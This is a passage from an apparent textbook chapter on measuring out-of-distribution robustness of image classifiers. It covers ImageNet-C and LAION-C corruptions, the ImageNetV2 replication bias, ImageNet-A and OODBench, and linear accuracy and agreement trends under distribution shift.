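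The corruption errors are 320/400 = 80% for fog and 140/250 = 56% for brightness, which average 68%. This low average partly reflects the model's error on clean images, which is half the baseline's. A second measure, the relative mCE, therefore subtracts each model's clean error at every severity before taking the ratio. For fog this gives (320 − 100)/(400 − 200) = 110%, so fog adds more errors to the model than to the baseline. For brightness the figure is 80%.

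Real networks of the time showed the same pattern. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, had a clean error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, with an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that several years of better architectures had made classifiers more accurate but barely changed their robustness as such. (The relative mCE measures only the accuracy lost to corruption, so it has the weakness that effective robustness was designed to fix.) Some newer and larger networks did better on both measures. ResNeXt-101, with a clean error of 21.0%, reached an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

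A companion test, which needs no labels, shows a classifier a short sequence in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, and counts how often the classifier's answer changes. When the picture slowly changed size, a smaller network, ResNet-18, switched its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

### How data augmentation raised the scores

*Data augmentation* means training on randomly altered copies of the training pictures as well as the originals. Training on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions would be the quickest way to get a good score on it, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged this because researchers would then overestimate their models' robustness. They supplied four other corruptions for tuning, including speckle noise and spatters of mud or rain on the lens.

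The best-known recipe that respects the rule comes from Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*. For each training picture, the program

1. makes three altered versions, each by applying one to three random operations, such as a rotation;
2. blends the three versions with random weights;
3. blends the result with the original picture, again with a random weight.

Training also penalises the network when its predictions for the original image and two such blends differ. Blending keeps the images varied while preventing a long chain of operations from ruining them. The researchers removed every operation that overlapped with ImageNet-C, including contrast and brightness changes, and used no noise or blur.

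AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6% to 68.4% and its clean error slightly, from 23.9% to 22.4%. Adding images repainted in other artistic styles brought the mCE down to 64.9% but raised the clean error to 25.2%. Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable, since the untreated ResNet-50 scored 80.6% here and 76.7% in the original paper. Most of the benefit came from the variety of the augmentations. On corrupted CIFAR-10, random chains of operations alone cut one network's error from 26.9% to 17.0%, and the full recipe cut it to 11.2%. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness.

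### Whether training on one corruption helps with another

A good score after augmentation could mean that the network now handles damaged pictures in general, or only damage like that in its training. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found strong evidence for the second explanation. They trained copies of a ResNet-50 on one distortion each. Every copy beat human observers by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on, but on other distortions the training helped in a few cases and hurt performance in some.

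Their most striking case involves two kinds of noise that look similar to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. A network trained on the first performed at chance level on the second. Training on eight distortions at once did not solve the problem. When the researchers left one of the two noises out of training, accuracy on it was only 11 to 14%. Guessing among the 16 categories would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%.

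Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found something close to the opposite. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on clean images and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise of carefully tuned strength to half of each batch. This beat almost every earlier method on ImageNet-C. They then replaced the fixed noise with a small network that learned which noise most confused the classifier, and trained the two against each other. Accuracy rose again, including on corruptions other than noise. When the learned noise could form small clumps, which look like snow, accuracy on the snow corruption improved. Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used far stronger noise.

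In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on various simple alterations, none of them a blur, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric alterations helped, but colour alterations did not. Geometric alterations helped because several slightly shifted copies of a photograph laid over one another look like a blur. A researcher can therefore follow the rule against training on the test corruptions and still train on something very similar to them.

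To measure the likeness, Mintun and colleagues run a sample of pictures through a trained network before and after an alteration *t*, and record the average change in the features that the network computes:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

This gives every alteration a position in a space. The distance from an augmentation recipe to a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average position to the nearest alteration in a large sample *A* from the recipe:

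$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

"On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness" measures the distance from a corruption to the nearest training alteration, rather than the average one, because a network needs few similar examples. When the training pictures contained a mix of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost no impulse noise was left in the mix. Across 512 recipes, built from every combination of nine simple alterations, a shorter distance went with a lower error. The rank correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, though it was poor for brightness.

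They then wrote 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least like ImageNet-C's, and set the severities so that the two tests would be about equally hard for an ordinary network. The figures below are error rates for ResNet-50, not divided by AlexNet's, and the gains are reductions in error compared with standard training.

| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, dissimilar corruptions | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, dissimilar |
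|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment (automatically tuned mix of alterations) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Learned noise, from Rusak and colleagues | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix plus DeepAugment (alterations inside an image network) | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

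Patch Gaussian and AugMix scored the same on the familiar test but differed by four points on the new one. Every recipe lost some of its gains on the new test. Those with varied alterations kept more than half, while Patch Gaussian, which only adds noise in patches, kept an eighth. Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, so it is unlikely that the new corruptions were simply harder. The pessimistic and optimistic findings are compatible because robustness carries over to corruptions similar to the training alterations, and more varied alterations resemble a wider range of corruptions.

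The result also depends on which corruptions researchers happened to program. Without two of the ten new ones, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have scored 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for standard training. Mintun and colleagues suggest treating each corruption as one example in a test set. ImageNet-C would then have only 15 examples, despite its thousands of photographs, and its four extra corruptions are too similar to those 15 to serve as an independent check.

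### LAION-C and models trained on the web

All of this assumes that the developer knows what the training images contain. ImageNet is curated and contains little blur or noise. Many newer models train on LAION, which consists of images and captions gathered from the web with little filtering. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched it for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found images with similar noise, blur, weather and compression artefacts. If a model trained on LAION recognises a blurred dog, it may have generalised well, or its training set may have included blurred dogs.

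Blur in the training data makes ImageNet-C results hard to interpret, but it does not guarantee a good score. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists average failure rates on the test of 39.3% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 38.4% for a small CLIP model trained on 400 million LAION images. A larger CLIP model trained on two billion web images had a failure rate of 15.4%.

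Li and colleagues wanted distortions that would be rare even on the web. They programmed six, each at five intensities, and applied them to 4,368 ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 everyday categories such as dog, boat and chair. The table describes the distortions and gives accuracy averaged over the intensities. EVA-G scores highest among the models listed.

| Distortion | What the program does | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Best person | Average person |
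|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of a grid with another photograph of similar colour | 48.8% | 42.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short coloured strokes | 53.6% | 45.4% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and separates the colours | 70.8% | 65.1% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 97.2% | 80.1% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
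| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, squares and stars | 81.0% | 54.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | Pastes small pieces of other photographs at random | 53.4% | 36.5% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| All six | | 67.5% | 54.1% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2% overall, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so these scores are not the limits of current models.

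The human figures come from 19 students, who judged 11,400 pictures in a darkened cabin. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, had two more seconds to click on a category, and earned a bonus for accuracy. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people judged each one, and the "best person" overall must be a composite of different people. Even so, the change since 2018 is large. That year, Geirhos and colleagues found people more robust than networks on nearly every distortion, although people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. By 2025 the best models were well ahead of the best people on three of the six distortions and close to them on the others.

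Models and people also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues suspect that models often identify an object from the background still visible between the stickers. Relying on the background can produce correct labels, but it would fail when the object appears in an unusual place.

Besides the web search, Li and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that these distortions were unfamiliar to the models. First, a standard measure of the distance between two collections of images was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Second, the models performed worse on LAION-C. The second is weak evidence on its own, since an image can also be hard to classify because the object is barely visible. At the highest intensity, the geometric shapes cover 93% of the object.

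Another experiment addresses part of that objection. The researchers further trained a large model on more than 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy on stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, and on each of the other five distortions it ended above 80%. On the strongest vertical lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Most of the pictures therefore still contained enough information to identify the object.

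Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Back to Source*, used LAION-C to study models that adapt to unlabelled pictures as they arrive. They ran ImageNet-C at its highest severity but LAION-C only at its middle severity, because of LAION-C's "significant difficulty".

### Why a fixed test expires

The vertical-line pictures did not change, but after that further training they were no longer out-of-distribution for the model, because its training set now contained others like them. The same thing happened on a larger scale to ImageNet-C. Its files have not changed since 2019, but the training sets of the models tested on it have grown to include many similar images. Programmed blur may still be a good OOD test for a hospital model trained only on clean scans.

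LAION-C can become outdated in the same way. Its images are public, and although Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on them, a program that gathers images from the web may not exclude them. A tester can then write new corruptions, which takes little effort compared with collecting new photographs. If the tester knows what the model trained on, Mintun and colleagues' procedure could automate part of the selection by generating many candidates and keeping the least familiar ones.

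A more awkward problem is that new corruptions have to become stranger to stay unfamiliar. Li and colleagues think that models trained on LAION have probably been exposed to all realistic corruptions, and they accept that a new test may have to be "highly artificial". Some of their distortions have rough real-world counterparts. A checkerboard of light and dark is a little like sunlight through a blind, glitches occur in broken video streams, and scattered shapes resemble the confetti that Geirhos and colleagues used as an example of something people can see through the first time they encounter it. Others, such as vertical strokes and photographic mosaics, occur mostly in art.

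Li and colleagues describe LAION-C as a proxy for unforeseen challenges. That would be a good reason to use it if models that do well on it also do well on unfamiliar real-world pictures, but their experiments mainly compare it with other test sets built for ImageNet models. Across 40 models, about 83% of model pairs rank in the same order on LAION-C and ImageNet-C. This result is some evidence of how models handle programmed distortions, but little evidence of how they would handle pictures from a new camera.

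The premise that the web contains every realistic corruption also seems too strong. People mostly upload pictures that came out well. The web has plenty of misty landscapes, but probably few frames from a factory camera with oil on its lens, or scans from a machine with a failing detector. Realistic corruptions can therefore be unfamiliar to a model used with such equipment, and someone who knows the equipment could program them.

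### Cause and dose

Programmed corruptions are most useful for testing the effect of a particular kind of degradation. The clean and altered pictures show the same object from the same angle, so if accuracy falls when the program adds blur, blur is the cause. A comparison between two hospitals can rarely isolate a single cause, because the scanners, patients and staff all differ at once.

Testing at several severities shows how quickly a model's failure rate rises as the corruption gets stronger. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, ResNet-50's failure rate climbs from 16.4% at the mildest severity to 65.4% at severity five, the strongest, while the best CLIP model's climbs from 5.4% to 29.6%. The CLIP model at severity five does about as well as ResNet-50 between severities two and three. A factory could use such a curve to decide when a camera lens needs cleaning,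 if it first matched the program's severities to the dirt on its own lenses.

Whether the corruption is unfamiliar hardly matters for this purpose, and researchers continue to apply the old ones to new kinds of model. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models that handle both images and text on multiple-choice questions with 19 corruptions, and found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy. Some wrong answers had changed to right ones, while the models' confidence across the options became less reliable. Plotting only accuracy against corruption severity can therefore hide early damage.

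A corruption program changes only what it was programmed to change. ImageNet-C's fog is a random cloud pattern laid over a flat photograph. The program has no depth information, so the fog does not thicken with distance as real fog does. Its snow is also added on top of the existing scene, so in a photograph of a street in July, the pedestrians still wear T-shirts, the parked cars have clean roofs and the kerb is visible. A driving system could pass at all five severity levels without having to find a person in a white coat beside a snowbank.

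## Test sets newly collected from the world

A photograph of a real snowy street contains the snow on the road, the buried kerb and the snow-covered cars without anyone having to program them. But people have to take the photograph and check what it shows. ImageNetV2, a test set intended to have as little shift as possible, is a good example of how much work this takes and how easily it goes wrong. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes how it was made by building ImageNet's test set a second time, with new photographs but the same source and labelling procedure.

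For almost ten years, researchers had chosen between models by their scores on the same photographs, so the top-scoring models might just have suited those particular photographs. Testing the models on new photographs would show whether this had happened.

### Building ImageNetV2

Recht and colleagues followed the original recipe closely:

1. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr as the ImageNet team had done, and kept only pictures uploaded in a similar period, because cars and mobile phones had since changed their looks.
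2. They showed grids of 48 candidate pictures to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each grid came with the definition of one class, and workers ticked every picture that contained the object. Some pictures from the original test set were mixed in.
3. At least ten workers judged each picture. The share who ticked it is its *selection frequency*.
4. For each of the 1,000 classes, they drew ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the original pictures. If 40% of the original goldfish had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, so did four of the ten new goldfish.
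5. They looked through the chosen pictures themselves and removed those with wrong labels.

Workers earned 10 cents a grid. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later had 40 workers judge every picture in the finished set, at 20 to 23 cents a grid. With ten of the 10,000 new pictures in each grid, this required at least 40,000 grids, or roughly $8,000 to $9,200 in wages. A research group can afford that, but a program that adds fog would have altered the same number of labelled pictures for almost nothing.

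Every classifier did worse on the new pictures. The table gives five of them, with their rank among all the models tested.

| Model | Original test | New test | Loss | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 points | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 points | 43 | 44 |
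| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points | 64 | 64 |

Chance cannot explain losses of this size, since sampling error with 10,000 pictures is at most about one point either way. Yet the ranking hardly changed. A straight line predicts the new accuracy well:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}} - 20.2\%$$

Each point of accuracy that models gained on the original test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, so the more accurate models lost less. In a parallel experiment on CIFAR-10, the gain was 1.7 points. If researchers had been tuning their models to the original test set, the most recent models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that such overfitting was an unlikely cause of the drop, though they could not rule out a form that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

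Recht et al. suspected that the labelling step contributed to the accuracy drop on their new ImageNet test set. They drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, with stricter requirements for how many workers had selected each image. When the average selection frequency rose from 0.73 to 0.85, the average accuracy drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. At 0.93, the models scored an average of 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. All three new sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs of the same classes, yet average accuracy differs by up to 14 points between them.

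### A bias in the matching

The original pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly below ImageNetV2's, so the new pictures should have been a little easier, if anything. Engstrom and colleagues found out why the new pictures were not easier.

They explain it with coins. Suppose one pile holds trick coins that always land heads, and another holds fair coins. To find fair coins that "match" the trick ones, a tester flips each fair coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. The matched coins have the same record as the trick coins, but about half of their next ten flips will come up tails.

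ImageNet's pictures had already been through a filter, while the raw Flickr candidates included many poor ones. So when seven workers out of ten tick a Flickr candidate, it is more likely to be a mediocre picture that got lucky than an ImageNet picture with the same score would be. Matching the scores leaves the new set harder than the old one. In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues describe the true selection frequencies of the Flickr pool by a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. With *n* workers per picture, the matched set turns out to be a blend:

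$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

If α and β are both 2, ten workers give a set that is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the ImageNet share rises to 91%, and it approaches 100% as the number of workers grows.

The new measurements fit this account. With 40 workers per picture, the original test set averaged 85.2% and ImageNetV2 averaged 80.7%. Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the matching on the earlier team's data with five workers per picture instead of ten, which increased the accuracy loss from 12 points to 14. After correcting for the bias, they estimate that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point loss remain unexplained. The slope of the line falls to 1.01 ± 0.09, so it is no longer clear that newer models made the extra progress they appeared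 to make.

Weaknesses in the models may not fully explain even the remaining 3.6-point drop. Some workers select pictures more readily than others, which adds noise that the correction ignores. Also, two groups of workers, several years apart, had approved the original pictures, while only one group had approved the new ones.

This seriously weakens ImageNetV2 as proof that classifiers collapse under a tiny change. Most of the loss came from pictures that were less clear-cut than the team that built the test set believed. The loss is still real, because people do about as well on the new pictures as on the old ones. Classifiers seem to lose more accuracy than people do when the object is a little less obvious. The team was careful and tried to change nothing, yet it still produced a different distribution, and it took a second team and hundreds of thousands of judgements to find out how.

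ObjectNet, another test set from 2019, takes the opposite approach and stages the shift. It contains household objects photographed in a variety of scenes, so that models get less help from the usual backgrounds and angles. For example, a staged photograph can show a kettle on a bed, where few people would otherwise photograph one. ObjectNet has 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's. A later re-examination found problems with some of its labels, but a substantial loss of accuracy remained after allowing for them. Staging lets testers control what changes, which they cannot do with scraped photographs. But people's ordinary photographs don't have the mix of scenes that the testers asked for, so testers cannot use accuracy on a staged set to forecast the accuracy of an app.

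### Letting models pick the pictures

An easier method is to automatically search a large collection of existing photographs, rather than a perturbation set, for ones that make the model fail. Every photograph is realistic because a camera took it, and most come with some sort of label. The program simply runs a model on all of them and keeps the ones the model gets wrong.

Hendrycks and other researchers built ImageNet-A by downloading labelled pictures from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and other sources, and keeping those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The set covers 200 of ImageNet's classes.

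Choosing pictures because a classifier fails on them produces what Taori and colleagues call a "knee" in the results. Classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet score close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the rate expected from guessing. Above ResNet-50, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A rise from 10% to 50% on ImageNet-A may therefore correspond to a gain of no more than five points on ordinary ImageNet.

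The cause is much the same as with the coins. A photograph can enter the set because it is difficult for any classifier or because of some quirk of ResNet-50, and later models don't share all of its quirks. ResNet-50 has zero accuracy on the set by construction, however robust it is. Taori and colleagues note that on test sets collected without such a filter, accuracy initially dropped less, but later models recovered the loss more slowly. ImageNet-A is therefore good for finding pictures worth examining, but close to useless for measuring how much accuracy models similar to ResNet-50 lose under a shift.

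*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to vision-language models, which take images and text together. Its photographs come from four existing human-annotated datasets, two of everyday scenes and two of city streets filmed from cars. Two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, score how well each image matches the name of each object in it. A model flags an image-object pair if the score is very low or if the name of something else scores higher. Pairs flagged by both models form the hard set, and pairs flagged by only one form the easier set. People then inspected samples. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions of the form "Does this image contain a handbag?", each balanced by its negation, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

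| Model | Ordinary pairs | Flagged by one model | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision (11B) | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2.5 (8B) | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |

These are low scores for such simple questions. The paper appeared in 2026, but the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do. The scores also depend on the prompt. When Lin and colleagues asked for step-by-step analysis, Gemini's score on the hardest pairs rose to 73.5%, while GPT-4o's score on ordinary pairs fell to 78.1%.

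Lin and colleagues argue that the pairs are out-of-distribution because captions mostly mention the main subject of a picture. A model trained on captions may have been trained on thousands of street scenes with a handbag at the edge, but few whose captions include the word "handbag". They report that for 49 of 50 open models, at most 5% of comparable pairs appeared in the training data. The argument is plausible, but the photographs come from well-known collections, and at least one of these, COCO, is a common source of training data. Tiny, half-hidden objects are also hard to see, so the test probably measures both unfamiliarity and difficulty, and a low CLIP score could result from either.

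Using two pickers seems to reduce the effect of any one picker's quirks. The tested models scored highest on pairs picked by a single model, which suggests that some of those pairs reflected mistakes only that model makes. Scores fell when two models had to agree, then in most cases rose slightly with three or four. Switching to similar pickers changed the tested models' accuracy by at most 2.2 points.

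A search of this sort, however, can only return photographs that somebody has already taken and labelled. It can't find pictures from the new scanner if no one has uploaded any.

### Comparing 204 classifiers

Collected test sets made it possible to ask whether the cheap synthetic tests measure the same thing. Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet classifiers through 213 test conditions. They describe 78 as standard models, 86 as models with some robustness technique, and 30 as models trained on far more data than ImageNet. (The three figures, as printed, add up to 194.)

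The synthetic conditions included 38 kinds of corruption, pictures repainted in other styles, and PGD attacks. The seven natural shifts fall into three types:

- *Dataset shifts* come from collecting pictures in another way. They are ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and two sets of single frames taken from videos.
- *Consistency shifts* use the neighbours of those video frames. For each chosen frame, a model's shifted accuracy is its accuracy on the worst frame within ten either side, all of which look nearly the same to a person.
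- *Adversarially filtered shifts* consist of pictures picked because a model failed on them. ImageNet-A is the only one.

Taori and colleagues tested whether models' robustness on synthetic tests predicts their natural robustness. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For the accuracy lost under PGD attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

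Hardly any model rose more than two points above the line on ImageNetV2, and such small variation could by itself explain a weak correlation. But the other natural shifts led to similar conclusions. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, tracked dataset shifts better than the average over all corruptions did, but models trained on brightness changes or blur gained no substantial effective robustness on dataset shifts. The classifiers that cope with blur may share some other property that helps them on dataset shifts.

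Attack-trained models had one success, on the consistency shifts, where their effective robustness averaged +6.7 points on one video set and +4.9 on the other. This makes sense, because neighbouring frames differ by small changes of the kind these models had trained against. But their relative robustness was negative: attack-trained versions of ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the untreated model on the shifted frames of the first set and 0.7 points less accurate on the second, because the training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much.

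Training on larger and more varied data was the only measure that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On the dataset shifts, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of +2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had +1.5. A large dataset did not guarantee a gain, since one network trained on 300 million pictures had −0.23. In the best case on ImageNetV2, extra data reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5.

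Results were better on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. Extra data added up to 29.1 points of effective robustness, and AugMix combined with DeepAugment added 11.2. An adversarially trained network with an altered architecture gained 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 points of relative robustness. Paintings change textures and colours much as the augmentation programs do, so synthetic training can help with a natural shift that resembles the synthetic changes.

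All of these classifiers date from 2020 or earlier, so the study provides little evidence about today's large models. Researchers still use its test sets. For example, *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) evaluates on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, but its networks are small and distinguish only 100 classes, 15 of which are in ImageNet-A.

Ponnock's paper also uses "effective robustness" to mean shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy. The two definitions can disagree. On the ImageNetV2 line given earlier, a model with 60% ordinary accuracy should score 46.4% on the new pictures, and a model with 80% should score 68.6%. Two models with exactly these scores have no effective robustness by Taori and colleagues' definition, but their ratios are 0.77 and 0.86, so the second looks more robust by Ponnock's. In Ponnock's experiments, longer training raised the ratio but lowered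 robustness measured from the line. Anyone comparing figures from different papers has to check which definition each one uses.

### Accuracy on the line

The bounds for learning across domains allow a model to have almost any accuracy when the shift is large, so it is surprising that a straight line closely predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 from accuracy on the original test set. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) tested how general this pattern is with more than 3,000 trained models. It found similarly close linear fits for new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for simulated fog, and for satellite pictures taken in later years. Neural networks fell on the same line as much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures. Training for longer, or on more pictures of the same kind, moved a model along the line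 but not off it.

The lines are straightest on the *probit* scale, a close relative of the logit scale. It replaces an accuracy by $\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc})$, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z*. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line might appear. Suppose each picture has a difficulty τ, and difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A classifier with skill *s* labels a picture correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Averaging over the pictures gives

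$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

This is a straight-line function of *s* on any test set, so the transformed accuracies on two test sets are straight-line functions of each other.

For example, if σ = 1 on both tests and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5, the accuracy of a classifier with skill 1 falls from 76.0% to 63.8%, and that of a classifier with skill 2 falls from 92.1% to 85.6%. The better classifier loses about half as many points, although the shift is identical. Recht and colleagues do not claim that this is the true explanation, but under it, a line would mean that the new pictures are harder in the same way as the old ones, so a single number per classifier is enough to predict its accuracy.

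### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A line would let developers predict accuracy in a new setting, but fitting one seems to require labelled pictures from that setting. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this for neural networks. They take many pairs of networks and measure how often the two give the same answer:

$$\mathrm{Agr}(h, h') = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}\{h(x) = h'(x)\}\big]$$

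Measuring agreement between models needs no labels. Agreement on shifted pictures, plotted against agreement on ordinary ones, fell on a line whenever accuracy did, and the two lines nearly coincided. R² below is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

| Shift | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
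| CIFAR-10 with simulated fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.834 | 0.870 |
| Later satellite pictures | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.954 |
| New wildlife cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 | 0.700 | 0.411 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.373 | 0.381 |

To estimate a network's shifted accuracy, a developer fits the agreement line and applies it to the network's ordinary accuracy. On the satellite pictures, the agreement line has a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. An ordinary accuracy of 60% is 0.253 on the probit scale, so the estimate is 0.954 × 0.253 − 0.121 = 0.121, or 54.8%. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 53.1%. Where agreement follows a line, Baek and colleagues' estimates were off by two points or less on average. Where it does not, the developer can see from the poor fit that the estimate may be unreliable, though their method still did better than its rivals in these cases.

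*ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy under distribution shift, also finds simple agreement useful for ranking models. The rank correlation was 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.979 on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells. The models' confidence was a poor match for their accuracy on both sets, although the original theory behind the method assumed a good match.

These results are consistent with the proof that unlabelled inputs are not enough to determine accuracy in general. In the invented pneumonia example, the unlabelled X-rays were identical for both error rates, so an estimate based on agreement would have to be wrong for at least one of them. Agreement works because many real shifts are less difficult than this example. Like the confidence-threshold method, it requires collecting pictures from the new setting, but not labelling them.

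### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues had already found an exception in the tissue pictures. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%, so ordinary test accuracy would hardly help a hospital choose between them. Training on strongly altered copies of the pictures narrowed the range but did not eliminate it.

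However, they saw no case in which better ordinary accuracy went with worse shifted accuracy. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports several such cases, on the tissue pictures and on four of five other data sets. If that happens, the usual practice of keeping the model with the best ordinary accuracy will discard the most robust one.

The likely cause is a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that helps on the training data but fails elsewhere, like the white background behind the shop's kettles. A model that relies more on the background does better on shop photographs and worse on kitchen ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes another contributing cause, which arises when some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many irrelevant features. A model can then use those features to fit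 the wrong labels, which can be enough to make the relation negative.

Such cases may be hidden in test sets where better models have higher overall accuracy. For example, a shifted test set might contain 700 wildlife photographs taken by day and 300 taken in infrared. If a better model raises accuracy on the daytime photographs from 70% to 85% but lowers it on the infrared ones from 50% to 35%, overall accuracy still rises from 64% to 70%.

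Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, wrote a program to look for groups like the infrared pictures. It gives each shifted picture *j* a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}},\, \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}^{\,s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

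The first term is the correlation, across models, between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the weighted pictures. The second keeps the group's size near a chosen number *S*.

On photographs from an unfamiliar wildlife camera, the correlation over all pictures was 0.89. The program found 1,000 pictures, about 16% of the total, with a correlation of −0.77. Many of these showed bobcats that were partly hidden or filmed in infrared. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over the full set but −0.60 over a group containing 77% of it. On drawings from the PACS dataset, by contrast, the largest group it could find with a clear negative correlation contained only about 6% of the pictures.

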